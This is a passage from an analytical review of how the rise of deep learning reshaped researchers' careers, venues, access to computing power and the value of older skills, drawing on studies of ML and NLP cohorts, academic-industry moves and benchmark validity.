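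Bao and colleagues reasonably attribute the weak result to lost statistical power, because this test gives each scientist one label for a whole decade. But the two tests also measure different things. The main equation shows that a scientist's papers did slightly worse in years when they resembled the scientist's earlier work. The paired comparison tests whether people who persisted ended up with less-cited papers than similar people who did not, which is closer to what someone planning a career would want to know. It provides no clear evidence of a penalty for persisting.

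Luck in researchers' earlier choice of subject also mattered. Among scientists near the middle of the cohort, those whose pre-2013 papers were somewhat closer to deep learning later published 1.65 papers a year, compared with 1.50 for those somewhat further away. They were also slightly more likely to persist, presumably because they had less reason to move.

### Prolific authors and long-standing teams

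The scientists who published the most changed direction the least. Each additional paper in the previous year was associated with a persistence score about 3.2 points higher. The link with earlier citations was much weaker, with a rise of ten percentile points in the previous year's impact associated with only 0.15 points more persistence. When Bao and colleagues write that successful scientists adapted more slowly, "successful" therefore mainly means having published many papers. The coin-toss effect may also explain part of this, since people who publish a lot in one year tend to do so in the next.

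Scientists who kept the same coauthors also changed less. In the first years after 2013, the teams that published at the two conferences were unusually experienced, and then they increasingly took on new coauthors. Working with new people is an obvious way to learn a method, although the records don't show who taught whom. Some teams with a long shared history also changed, including the Oxford vision group and the Edinburgh translation group.

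Age does not seem to have been much of an obstacle. Within the cohort, productivity rose with the number of years since a scientist's first publication, and impact hardly changed.

### Who stopped publishing at ICML and NeurIPS

In 2012, 1,398 members of the cohort published at one of the two conferences. That number fell to 791 in 2013 and 588 by 2015, before rising to 841 by 2022. Bao and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that adapting took time and effort.

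The fall in 2013 is not good evidence of a shock, however. The cohort includes people whose only paper appeared in 2012 but excludes those whose first paper appeared in 2013, so the number of active members would have fallen anyway. Suppose that 400 regulars publish every year, along with 600 newcomers who never publish there again. A cohort of everyone who had published by 2012 would have 1,000 active members in 2012 and 400 in 2013, even if nothing had happened to the field.

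Researchers could separate ordinary losses from the effects of deep learning by studying an earlier cohort. They could take everyone with a paper at the same conferences between 1998 and 2007 and follow them from 2008 under the same rules. The drop in 2008 would show how many people normally disappear once the selection period ends, and only a larger drop in 2013 would point to deep learning. They would have to adjust for the number of papers the conferences accepted in each period. They could also compare against a cohort from a neighbouring field whose methods did not change after 2012. Bao and colleagues report neither comparison, so their figures don't show how many scientists left because of deep learning.

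The recovery after 2015 calls for the same caution, because NeurIPS grew. By Jurgens's count, it published about 370 papers a year from 2010 to 2014 and about 1,000 a year from 2015 to 2020, so a few hundred more members of the cohort could return even as the cohort's share of the programme shrank.

The records show more about which scientists left. An increase of one standard deviation in earlier productivity multiplied the odds of leaving by 0.45, which would lower an even chance of leaving to about 31%. Higher impact and a longer career also reduced the odds, by 16% and 11%. Those who left were still experienced, having first published 13 years earlier on average, compared with 15 years for those who stayed.

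Researchers who had stayed with the same topics before 2013 were not clearly more or less likely to leave once Bao and colleagues had accounted for the other factors. This is evidence against the idea that inflexible researchers were driven out, but it doesn't rule it out, because a scientist who had moved among several statistical topics before 2013 might still have refused to work on neural networks afterwards. People with few papers tend to leave first even when a field is stable, so the missing comparison matters here too.

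Bao and colleagues added the missing scientists back into the citation results under different assumptions. The penalty grew slightly when they assumed that each leaver had kept the same impact as before, and it vanished when they assumed that every leaver's impact had fallen to zero. Zero is an extreme assumption, since people who left might have done well elsewhere, but the estimated penalty depends heavily on what is assumed about scientists whose later work is unknown.

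The founding of ICLR explains few of the early departures. Only 65 members of the cohort, or 1.2%, submitted papers to the first conference in 2013, although they wrote or co-wrote 77% of the papers it accepted. Through 2017, ICLR accounted for 6.8% of the cohort's papers at the three conferences. Adding these papers to the main analysis lowered the penalty only slightly.

Bao and colleagues also tried to find 40 of the leavers through preprints, papers that authors post online without waiting for a conference or journal. Two thirds of the searches matched at least three different people, so the team gave up, and what the leavers did next remains unknown.

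### Where established NLP researchers went

For the NLP study, Jurgens gathered papers from 23 conferences and journals in NLP, machine learning and general AI. A language model classified each paper as NLP or not from its title and abstract, without being given the venue. Jurgens counted researchers as established if they had at least three NLP papers between 2015 and 2020 and if NLP made up at least half of their papers at these venues. Of the 5,403 who qualified, Jurgens kept the 4,181 who had at least one more NLP paper between 2021 and 2026.

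The other 1,222 candidates, or 23%, had none. The paper describes this step as removing people who had left research entirely, but it would also remove a researcher who moved to robotics and published at NeurIPS, one who published on language only in medical journals or speech conferences, or one who built language models at a company that kept the work secret. The count can also miss departures, because a researcher who left in 2021 with one joint paper still awaiting publication counts as active for the whole period.

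Even a perfect count would not show how many people large language models displaced, because some of the 1,222 must have been doctoral students who graduated and took other jobs, as many do in any period. For comparison, it would help to know how many researchers with three NLP papers between 2009 and 2014 published none in the following six years.

The change is easier to see among those who stayed. Jurgens compared the share of each person's papers that appeared at each kind of venue in 2015–2020 and in 2021–2026, then averaged the differences.

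| Venue | Average change in share, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Main NLP conferences | −19.2 |
| Findings | +14.8 |
| NLP workshops and resource conferences | −5.0 |
| NLP journals | +0.4 |
| General machine learning venues | +8.6 |
| General AI conferences (AAAI and IJCAI) | −4.6 |

The NLP conferences started the Findings series in 2020 for papers they consider sound but do not accept for the main programme. Most of the apparent departure from the main conferences was therefore a move to Findings. Together, the NLP venues lost 9.0 points.

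The changes should add up to zero, since one venue's gain in share is another's loss, but they add up to −4.9, and the paper does not explain why. The discrepancy is larger for papers on which the researcher was first or last author, positions that usually go to the people who did most of the work or led it. For these papers, the NLP venues lost 14.2 points and the machine learning venues gained only 5.6. Jurgens interprets the larger loss as a sign of strategic choice. A simpler possibility is that some researchers had no first- or last-author papers in the later period, and the calculation gave them a share of zero at every venue.

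The general direction is still credible because the yearly figures show the same trend. NLP venues published about 80% of the group's papers until 2020 and 63% in 2025, while the share at machine learning venues rose from about 4% in 2015 to 31%. The shift was similar at every career stage. The share of papers at NLP venues fell by 8.4 points less for the most-cited quarter of researchers than for the least-cited quarter.

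### New topics or new habits?

An NLP researcher might publish more at NeurIPS because they changed topics or because they began sending the same kind of work there. Jurgens separated these two causes with a method economists developed to study wage gaps. Suppose a group writes 80% of its papers on parsing and 20% on language models, and sends 5% of the parsing papers and 30% of the language-model papers to machine learning venues, or 10% of all its papers. Later the group divides its work equally between the topics and sends 10% of the parsing papers and 40% of the language-model papers to those venues, or 25% overall.

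The change in the mix of topics alone would have raised the share by 7.5 points at the old rates, or by 9 at the new ones. The average, 8.25 points, is the part due to topics. The other 6.75 points come from researchers sending papers on the same topic to different places.

With broad subject labels, Jurgens attributes 58% of the actual gain at machine learning venues to changed habits. With 50 finer topics, that share drops to about half. The finer analysis is more convincing because about three quarters of the papers shared a single broad label, "Artificial Intelligence", which would hide a move from parsing to language models. In the finer analysis only, changed topics account for practically all of the decline at NLP venues, and researchers who moved away from those venues had changed their topics more than those who stayed.

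The language model that identified NLP papers is another source of error. In a manual check, 21% of the papers it labelled as NLP at machine learning venues were about something else, often general methods tried out on a language model. Some of the apparent migration may therefore consist of papers that an older NLP researcher would not have recognised as NLP.

Newcomers also shifted toward machine learning venues. Jurgens looked at the first three NLP papers on which each new researcher was first author. The share who published most of the three at NLP venues fell from 84% among those who started in 2019 to 74% among those who started in 2024, while the share who published mostly at machine learning venues rose from 5% to 21%. Those who started in 2024 had only about two years to complete three papers, so that group contains unusually fast publishers, who may prefer different conferences.

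The same trend appeared in a smaller group of doctoral students after Jurgens accounted for where their advisers published, although adviser records were available for only 31% of them. Students may have been seeking more citations. Papers at machine learning venues received about 75% more than similar papers at NLP venues, and 118% more when both papers had the same author. Jurgens does not claim that the venue caused the difference, and two papers with similar abstracts can differ in quality.

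### The pivot penalty in the rest of science

Across science as a whole, papers that change direction usually have less impact. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) examined 37 million papers by researchers with at least five publications. They measured each change of direction, or pivot, by comparing the journals a paper cites with those the researcher cited in the previous three years. The pivot is 0 if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions, and 1 if it cites only journals the researcher had not cited in that period. If the earlier papers cited journals A and B equally and the new one cites only A, the pivot is about 0.3.

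Papers with the smallest pivots ranked on average at the 58th percentile for citations within their field and year, while those with the largest ranked at the 36th. Moving to a different broad field was associated with about a 40% lower chance of writing a paper in the top 5%. Nearly all preprints with the smallest pivots became published articles within five years, compared with about two thirds of those with the largest.

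Researchers who pivot may differ from those who don't, so Hill and colleagues looked for cases where outside events had pushed researchers to move. They compared researchers who had repeatedly cited a paper that was later retracted with similar researchers who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. After the retraction, those who had relied on the retracted paper moved further from their earlier work, and fewer of their new papers became highly cited. This is good evidence that the penalty for pivoting does not come only from weaker researchers choosing to pivot. But a retraction can also damage a line of research directly, so the move may not explain all of the decline.

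*Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a review of the working paper, objected that the rewards of a pivot might come later and that journals are a questionable substitute for fields. Hill and colleagues found similar penalties when they counted citations over two, five or ten years, and when they used fields instead of journals.

The objection about journals is stronger in computer science. Databases often treat each year's conference proceedings as a new journal, so a researcher who cites the same conference every year can appear to pivot without changing direction. Of the 153 fields that Hill and colleagues tested, ten showed no pivot penalty, and the three largest of those ten were small branches of computer science. The larger branches showed the usual penalty, although they have the same measurement problem.

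Changing field seems to set back even people with no scientific reputation to lose. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, studied 171,347 applications for doctoral programmes at one large American university. After adjusting for grades and other differences, they found that applicants who made an average-sized change of discipline had a 5.3% lower chance of admission. Those who enrolled completed their degrees at a rate about 11% lower at any given time, though their publications and citations were similar to those of other students. A recommendation from someone in the new field may have removed much of the disadvantage in admissions, but on the main measure this result could be due to chance. Changing discipline usually requires more new knowledge than changing method within one, so an NLP student who switched from parsing to language models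 was probably set back less.

### Why moving paid in one case and cost in the other

The studies' findings are more consistent than they seem. In the machine learning cohort, too, scientists who moved away from their earlier work fared worse, but in that they published fewer papers. Hill and colleagues' main figures give the average standing of published papers, which leaves out papers that researchers did not finish while learning a new method. Bao and colleagues counted only papers accepted by ICML and NeurIPS. If papers that marked a large change of direction were often rejected, as the preprints suggest, the rejections would lower a scientist's output without lowering the measured impact.

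Where researchers moved probably also affected how they fared. Someone who leaves a field after a retraction has to find a new subject and may have to win over readers who have never heard of them. A machine learning scientist who took up neural networks in 2015 could download the software and keep the same conferences, much of the same mathematics and many of the same readers, who were also turning to neural networks. Most pivots in Hill and colleagues' data lacked these advantages.

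Before 2013, persistence made almost no difference to impact at ICML and NeurIPS, so deep learning had no ordinary pivot penalty to reverse there. New topics may always have been more accepted at these conferences than in most of science, or the two measures may detect different kinds of change. A new method can greatly change a paper's abstract while the paper still cites the same conferences.

The persistence score does not record which way a scientist's work moved, so the idea that scientists gained by following the field remains a guess. Bao and colleagues have already calculated how close each scientist's papers were to deep learning before 2013. The same calculation for later papers would show whether the changes of direction that drew more citations were toward deep learning.

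## Computing power and the move from universities to companies

Some of the scientists counted as leaving, based on publication records, had probably gone to companies, where researchers publish much less. Companies paid well for people who understood deep learning, and they owned the computers it needed. Vision and language specialists who stayed at universities could master neural networks and still lack the computing power to train ones as large as those that had become the focus of the field.

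### What four graphics processors can train

Training AlexNet in 2012 took about a week on two graphics processors, which many university groups could afford. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) reports that the computation used to train machine learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. Moore's law, the usual yardstick for progress in chips, implies a doubling every two years. At those rates, a group whose machines kept up with Moore's law would have eight times as much computing power after six years, but training a typical model would take about 4,000 times as much.

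For *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues asked 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions what hardware they could use for a single project. In April 2024 the typical respondent could use four graphics processors for a few days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. The team recruited respondents through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth, so researchers short of hardware may have been more likely to answer. Access varied widely. A professor at an American liberal arts college had four gaming cards in a desktop computer, while a Swiss respondent expected the country's universities to get 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors.

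The team then timed a few training steps on such hardware and multiplied the time per step by the number of steps in the original training run to estimate how long well-known models would take to train. The table gives the results in days for Pythia, a family of language models built for research.

| Weights in the model | 4 RTX 3090 (gaming cards) | 4 A100 | 8 A100 | 4 H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
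| 160 million | 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 410 million | 35 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 billion | 77 | 18 | 9 | 8 |
| 2.8 billion | 485 | 71 | 35 | 31 |
| 6.9 billion | 1,769 | 170 | 77 | 69 |

A machine with four A100s cost about $85,000, and one with four H100s about $130,000. The A100 machine could train the billion-weight model in 18 days with carefully chosen settings, or in 41 days with the default settings.

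Much of the skill lies in managing memory. During training, each weight typically takes up 16 bytes: four for the weight itself, four for its gradient, and eight for two running averages. A model with 6.9 billion weights therefore needs about 110 gigabytes, but an A100 processor holds 80. Researchers can divide these numbers among several processors, move some of them to the computer's main memory, or delete intermediate results and recalculate them later. Each method takes extra time, but the freed memory lets a processor handle more text at once, which sometimes saves more time than the method adds. On average, the best combination of methods was 4.7 times as fast as the worst. Skill at making programs run fast could therefore partly make up for a small budget.

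Even so, 18 days is enough for only one successful run. To compare two designs fairly, a researcher might train each from three random starting points, which would take 108 days. Khandelwal and colleagues give an example of what happens when few groups can run such comparisons. Researchers at first gave much of the credit for CLIP, a 2021 network that connects images with text, to the formula its training minimised. Controlled experiments did not show until 2023 that the formula had received too much credit.

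Four A100s are far too few to train the largest models. At top speed, they perform about 10²⁰ operations a day. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which would take four A100s more than 250 years. By outside estimates, the largest models had reached that level by 2023. Nobody outside the companies knows the exact figures for today's leading models. According to the United Nations University's summary of Stanford's 2026 AI Index, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing details such as training time for several of their most demanding systems, while independent estimates of the computation keep rising.

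### Few large models, many papers

Besiroglu and colleagues studied 650 notable models, which had to be highly cited, historically important or the best at some task. Among the quarter that used the most computation for their time, academic laboratories produced about 65% in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. The newest count covers notable models of every size, and UNU attributes more than 90% of those released in 2025 to companies. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI found no notable model from a university in 2024. A model can qualify as notable by setting a record, which favours whoever has the most computing power, so these counts probably understate universities' overall contribution to research.

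Besiroglu and colleagues also looked at about 1.2 million papers in 25 areas of machine learning, published between 2012 and 2021. When terms such as "GPU" and "large-scale" became 10% more common in an area's abstracts, the share of its papers written only by academics fell by 1.7%. In machine translation it fell by 2.2%, and in language modelling by 2.8%. Papers that professors write with companies don't count as academic-only, so this share can fall even when academics keep working on the same topics.

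*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this. The team found no strong correlation between computing resources and whether the work came from a university or a company. They collected 6,517 papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, the large pretrained models that other people adapt, and surveyed 229 first authors. Senior authors were at universities for 4,851 of the papers and at companies for 1,425. Accepted papers used a median of four graphics processors.

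The data behind this result are sparse, because only about one paper in six stated how many processors were used. The team could compare 140 papers with their authors' own answers, and 65 authors had used more processors than they had reported, while 21 had used fewer. Counting processors also treats a gaming card as equal to an H100. When Hao and colleagues measured processing speed instead, companies dominated the top of the range.

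The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Only 13% of the papers that Hao and colleagues collected were about pre-training, and those used significantly more processors than the rest. Most of the others analysed, adapted or ran existing models, which four processors can often handle. Experiments that nobody at a university could afford are missing from the count because they produced no papers. Established researchers could therefore keep publishing on large models with modest hardware, but they mostly had to study models that companies had designed.

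Computing power was also less closely linked to influence than one might expect. Hao and colleagues found that citations correlated only modestly with the number of processors, but more strongly with processing speed. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) reports a similar finding for papers at leading NLP conferences.

Research spending also differs between universities. Allen and Taufer cite a survey of American computing departments in which annual research spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the latest year, while spending at the 10th and 25th percentiles barely changed. A specialist's chances of retraining on good hardware therefore depended partly on where they already worked.

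### Who moved to companies

The best data on where researchers went are in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026). Instead of relying on publications to track careers, the economists matched people who had published AI papers to confidential US Census employment records and followed 42,000 of them over two decades. The share working outside universities rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Much of that rise probably had causes other than deep learning, since it began more than ten years before AlexNet, but moves from universities to companies sped up around 2017. Most of the people behind the increase were young, and most joined large, long-established firms.

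After moving permanently to companies, researchers published 65% fewer papers a year on average and obtained far more patents, so some of the scientists who stopped publishing at ICML and NeurIPS may just have changed employers.

Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, looked only at professors. They searched LinkedIn for AI faculty at North American universities and found 211 who had left fully or partly between 2004 and 2018. One left in 2004, and 40 left in each of 2017 and 2018. Of these professors, 149 joined companies and 62 founded their own. Seventy of the 211 kept a university post. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind hired 22. In a check of four universities, the LinkedIn sample covered about 71% of AI professors, so the true number of departures was probably higher.

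The departures seem to have affected students. Gofman and Jin followed 504 people who graduated between 2010 and 2018 and then founded AI start-ups. When a university had lost unusually many tenured AI professors (one standard deviation more) four to six years before a class graduated, about 5% fewer of that class founded AI companies, and their start-ups raised about 20% less early funding. Departures one to three years before graduation had no clear effect. Gofman and Jin suggest that students had already had time to learn from the professors who left in those last three years, whereas many had arrived too late to learn from those who left earlier. They found no similar effect on other software start-ups, which makes a general decline at the university a less likely explanation. But founding a company is a narrow measure of education, and the result doesn't show whether the students who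 went into research were worse off.

In *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021) covered more people in less detail. From 786,118 papers published between 2000 and 2020, they selected about 60,700 researchers whose affiliations they could track for at least five years. Around 8% had moved from a university or public institute to a company. The team used a Cox model, which estimates how each characteristic changes a researcher's chance of making that move in a given year, provided they have not already made it.

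A university researcher who had published on deep learning was about 76% more likely to move to a company the following year than one who had not, after adjusting for seniority, gender, field and year. After also adjusting for citations, number of papers and links with coauthors, the difference shrank to 19%. Much of the demand for deep learning researchers may therefore have been demand for highly cited ones. Those who moved rose by about eight percentage points in the citation rankings compared with similar colleagues who stayed, then lost about 0.7 points of that lead each year.

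*Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) cites an estimate that 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into industry. This may have changed since. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22% between 2022 and 2024, and that the increase went to universities instead of companies. Graduates may have come to prefer academia, or companies may have been hiring fewer of them.

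### Better offers or obsolete skills?

Jurowetzki and colleagues found that researchers who worked on newer methods and had more citations were more likely to leave universities for companies. This suggests that obsolete skills were not the main reason for leaving, and it fits better with companies attracting researchers by offering more money and better computers. Most of the professors in Gofman and Jin's sample had tenure, so they were not leaving because a university had refused to keep them.

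Rising pay also suggests that companies were competing for researchers. Akcigit and colleagues estimate that, adjusted for inflation, pay for the top 1% of AI researchers in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, while pay for the top 1% in universities rose from $301,000 to $392,000. The earnings of researchers who moved to industry rose by 63% relative to those of similar researchers who changed jobs within academia.

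However, these studies could easily have missed people whose skills had become obsolete. Jurowetzki and colleagues left out everyone who last published before 2015, so their data would not include a Gaussian-mixture specialist who gave up research in 2013 to write business software. Gofman and Jin counted 43% of the departing professors as deep learning researchers, so more than half worked on other methods. Without the same figure for professors who stayed, we cannot tell whether either group was more likely to leave.

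The Census records could help answer the question, since they include people who have stopped publishing. Economists could classify researchers by the methods in their papers before 2012, then compare the later jobs and pay of kernel or Gaussian-mixture specialists with those of neural network researchers. If the specialists in older methods left more often and gained much less, that would be good evidence that some had been pushed out. A rise in pay alone would prove little, because industry pays more anyway, so even someone with outdated skills might gain by moving. The averages that Akcigit and colleagues report do not separate the two groups of researchers.

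It is also hard to tell how much of the attraction was pay and how much was computing power. Jurowetzki and colleagues had no salary data, and they say this limits what they can conclude about motives. At a workshop for the US National Science Foundation (NSF), reported in *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (Gil and Jha, 2024), participants said that many AI professors spend a day a week or more at a company because universities lack the computers and data they need. They do so even though they often cannot publish the work they do there. However, these jobs usually pay as well, and professors may be more willing to mention computers than money to a funding agency.

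Professors interviewed for Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) disagreed about whether these joint posts had become rarer since ChatGPT's release. But academics have continued to take leave from their universities. Jewish World Review's *AI poaching* names four who had recently done so, including the economists Chad Jones and Anton Korinek, who had joined Anthropic.

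### Public computers, open models and company credits

The United States has tried to narrow the gap with shared computers. The pilot of its National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million for a centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center, to run a permanent version. An older programme, ACCESS, gives researchers time on national supercomputers, but its current funding ends in 2027. Shared machines have helped researchers at well-equipped universities most. Allen and Taufer report that the most research-intensive universities supplied about 71% of the users of national computing resources between 2014 and 2023 and used roughly three quarters of the computing time.

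Such machines also suit AI research poorly in some ways. Participants at the NSF workshop said that applicants have to describe their experiments in advance, although in exploratory work the result of one experiment often determines the next. Conference deadlines come every few months, and a job that waits in a queue can finish too late for one. Many groups therefore prefer a small cluster of their own, even though doctoral students then spend research time repairing it and updating its software.

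Besiroglu and colleagues recommend reserving public computing time for work that companies are likely to neglect, such as interpretability (finding out how a network produces its answers), safety, and models for languages with few speakers. This would give academics a distinct role, but it would not help researchers with commercially attractive ideas.

Open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download, have probably done more for the average researcher. Using a model takes much less memory than training it. At two bytes per weight, a model with seven billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes, so it fits on one $1,300 gaming card. Hao and colleagues found that Meta's open-weight Llama models were the most commonly used in foundation-model papers. With the weights, a researcher can adapt a model or examine its internal calculations. But finding out how different training data would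 have changed the model still means training another one. Researchers also depend on companies continuing to release their models.

Companies also give academics access to closed models. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined ten schemes open in September 2026, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Stanford and the NAIRR pilot. Some offer credits for sending queries to a model, and others offer computing time or accounts. Anthropic had announced 10,000 free or discounted places for scientific research groups. Credits and accounts let researchers test how a model behaves, but usually don't let them inspect or change its weights.

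Nine of the ten schemes said clearly who could apply. Six did not say how long access would last, and seven published no measure of whether researchers used what they received. Lavinda had also won a 25-person workspace and asked the university's technology office for permission to use it, as its policy required even for free AI tools. Eighteen days later the office had issued a ticket number but no decision. One case cannot show how common such delays are, so Lavinda suggests that schemes report how many awards researchers use and how long they take to start.

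## Which skills kept their value

Careers are an imperfect guide to which skills kept their value, because jobs, pay and citations also depend on computing power, timing and luck. No known study directly measures how deep learning changed the value of knowledge of the problem, evaluation, mathematics, engineering or mastery of one method. The best indirect evidence comes from research in which applying an older skill to the new methods changed the conclusion. This evidence is strong for evaluation, reasonable for mathematics and thin for the rest.

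### Neural recommenders against simple ones

By the late 2010s, deep learning dominated research on recommender systems, which suggest films, products or articles. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, checked whether the new systems were better. In the proceedings of four leading conferences from 2015 to 2018, they found 18 papers that used deep learning to rank recommendations. They requested any missing code or data and waited 30 days, but could reproduce the results of only seven papers.

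They then repeated those seven papers' experiments with simple competitors added, and tried 35 combinations of settings for each competitor. One recommended the most popular items to everybody. Another looked for items with similar audiences. If *a* people chose one item, *b* chose another and *n* chose both, then

similarity = *n* / (√(*ab*) + *h*)

The setting *h* reduces the scores of items that few people have chosen. Suppose two obscure films have the same single viewer, while two popular films have 100 viewers each and share 50 of them. With *h* = 0, the obscure pair scores 1 and the popular pair 0.5, so the pair with one shared viewer ranks above the pair with 50. With *h* = 10, the scores fall to 0.09 and 0.45. One of the seven papers had tested its neural system against this method without using *h*.

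Six of the seven neural systems often lost to a simple method. On one dataset, the list of popular items put the right item in its top five 54% of the time, compared with 42% for the neural system. Another system appeared to beat every simple method by a huge margin, but its published test data contained far more popular items than a random sample would. On a fresh random sample, it did no better than the list of popular items. The seventh system clearly beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model from 2011. A longer follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural systems.

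The first study could not reproduce 11 of the papers, so nobody knows how they would have fared. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues also note that weak comparisons were already common in the field before neural networks.

### Old and new ways to train the same network

*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) examined claims of progress within deep learning. Metric learning trains a network to give similar images similar vectors, so that a program can find images like a given one. Researchers kept proposing new losses, the formulas that training minimises, and often reported more than double the accuracy of decade-old losses.

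Musgrave and colleagues tested 13 losses, and tested one of them again with a special way of choosing training examples. They used the same network throughout, tuned each loss without looking at the test images, and averaged the results of ten training runs. The table gives some of the results, as the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbour belonged to the same class.

| Loss | Year | Birds | Cars | Products |
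|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (network trained only on ImageNet) | – | 51.1 | 46.9 | 50.7 |
| Contrastive | 2006 | 68.1 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Triplet | 2006 | 64.2 | 79.1 | 72.7 |
| CosFace | 2018 | 67.3 | 85.5 | 75.8 |
| ArcFace | 2019 | 67.5 | 85.4 | 76.2 |
| FastAP | 2019 | 63.2 | 78.5 | 72.6 |

The contrastive loss from 2006 scored highest on bird images and was less than four points behind the best method on cars and products. Its poor reputation seems to come partly from a 2016 implementation that used only half as many pairs as there were images in a batch, so a batch of 32 images gave 16 pairs out of a possible 496. Most later papers copied the low scores instead of running the old loss themselves. Some papers also gave their own method a stronger starting network than its competitors, and most used the test results to decide when to stop training.

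"A Metric Learning Reality Check" shows that expertise in a recent method can be worth little more than expertise in an old one. To show this, Musgrave and colleagues needed only well-tuned baselines, separate test data and repeated runs, which a careful researcher would have known about before 2012. The result isn't evidence for handcrafted features, since every loss function in the study was used to train a deep network.

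### What do language-model benchmarks measure?

The same skills are still in short supply. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for large language models from six leading conferences. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Suppose two models answer 80% and 82% of 500 questions correctly. If the scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points, so the gap may be due to chance.

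Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. Bean and colleagues use the example of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that its creators presented as a test of reasoning, but which also requires reading comprehension and arithmetic. Models do significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because the originals were in their training data. The reviewers still consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but they doubt that its scores measure logical reasoning in general. Their percentages are approximate, because reviewers who assessed the same papers agreed only moderately.

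In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied a test that psychologists published in 1959 to 56 benchmarks, using results from 53 models. Benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank models in a similar order, and the rankings should be less similar when benchmarks measure different things. The rankings from BBQ, a test of social bias, were closer to those from the reasoning benchmarks than to those from the other bias benchmarks.

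BBQ's questions help explain this result. In one, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must choose who is strong. The correct answer is "not answerable". A biased model might choose John, but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias, so they may be presenting better reasoning as greater fairness.

Safety benchmarks with the same stated subject often gave conflicting results. Desai and colleagues point out that this doesn't necessarily make them bad tests, because a word such as "bias" can cover several separate things. The study took about 1,050 hours on H200 processors, or 11 days on four of them, so a university group with good hardware could do similar work.

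### The neural tangent kernel

Kernel methods use a function *K*(*x*, *x*′), the kernel, to measure how similar two inputs are. They predict an answer from a weighted sum of the new input's similarities to the training examples. Finding the weights is usually a convex problem, which has no poor local minima, so theorists could prove a good deal about it. Deep networks seemed much harder to analyse until Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) that infinitely wide networks trained by gradient descent behave like a kernel method.

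The proof treats the network as almost linear in its weights. Write *f*(*x*, *θ*) for the output, *θ* for all the weights and *θ*₀ for their starting values. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, write the approximation as

*f*(*x*, *θ*) ≈ *f*(*x*, *θ*₀) + ∇*f*(*x*, *θ*₀) · (*θ* − *θ*₀)

where ∇*f* lists how fast the output changes with each weight. The neural tangent kernel is

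*K*(*x*, *x*′) = ∇*f*(*x*, *θ*₀) · ∇*f*(*x*′, *θ*₀)

Two inputs are similar, in this sense, if a change in the weights would affect both outputs in much the same way.

The network *f* = *abx* has two weights, *a* and *b*, which both start at 1. If each weight rises by 0.01, the true output is 1.0201*x* and the linear approximation gives 1.02*x*. If each rises by 1, the true output is 4*x* and the approximation gives 3*x*. The approximation is therefore good only while the weights stay close to their starting values. In a very wide network with the usual scaling, each weight barely changes during training because so many weights contribute to the change in output. For squared error, theorists can then calculate the trained network's predictions without training it.

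Neural tangent kernel theory gave the mathematics of kernels a new use. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) credits the theory with a resurgence in the study of kernel regression. Younger theorists could learn the same mathematics, so established kernel specialists did not get all of the benefit.

But the approximation leaves out feature learning, which is what made deep learning different. The features in ∇*f*(*x*, *θ*₀) never change, so training only learns how to weight them. This is the older pipeline of a fixed feature extractor and a trainable classifier, except that the features come from random starting weights instead of a human designer. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) points out that a theory with a fixed kernel cannot explain how a network learns features. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the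 theory also does not fully explain how learning transfers between tasks.

In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) compared ordinary training with lazy training, in which a network is scaled so that its weights barely move. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, one wide network classified 61.7% of the test photographs correctly with lazy training and 89.7% with ordinary training. Another scored 56.7% and 91.0%. The lazy networks reached only 61% and 55% on the training photographs, so part of the gap came from the difficulty of training them.

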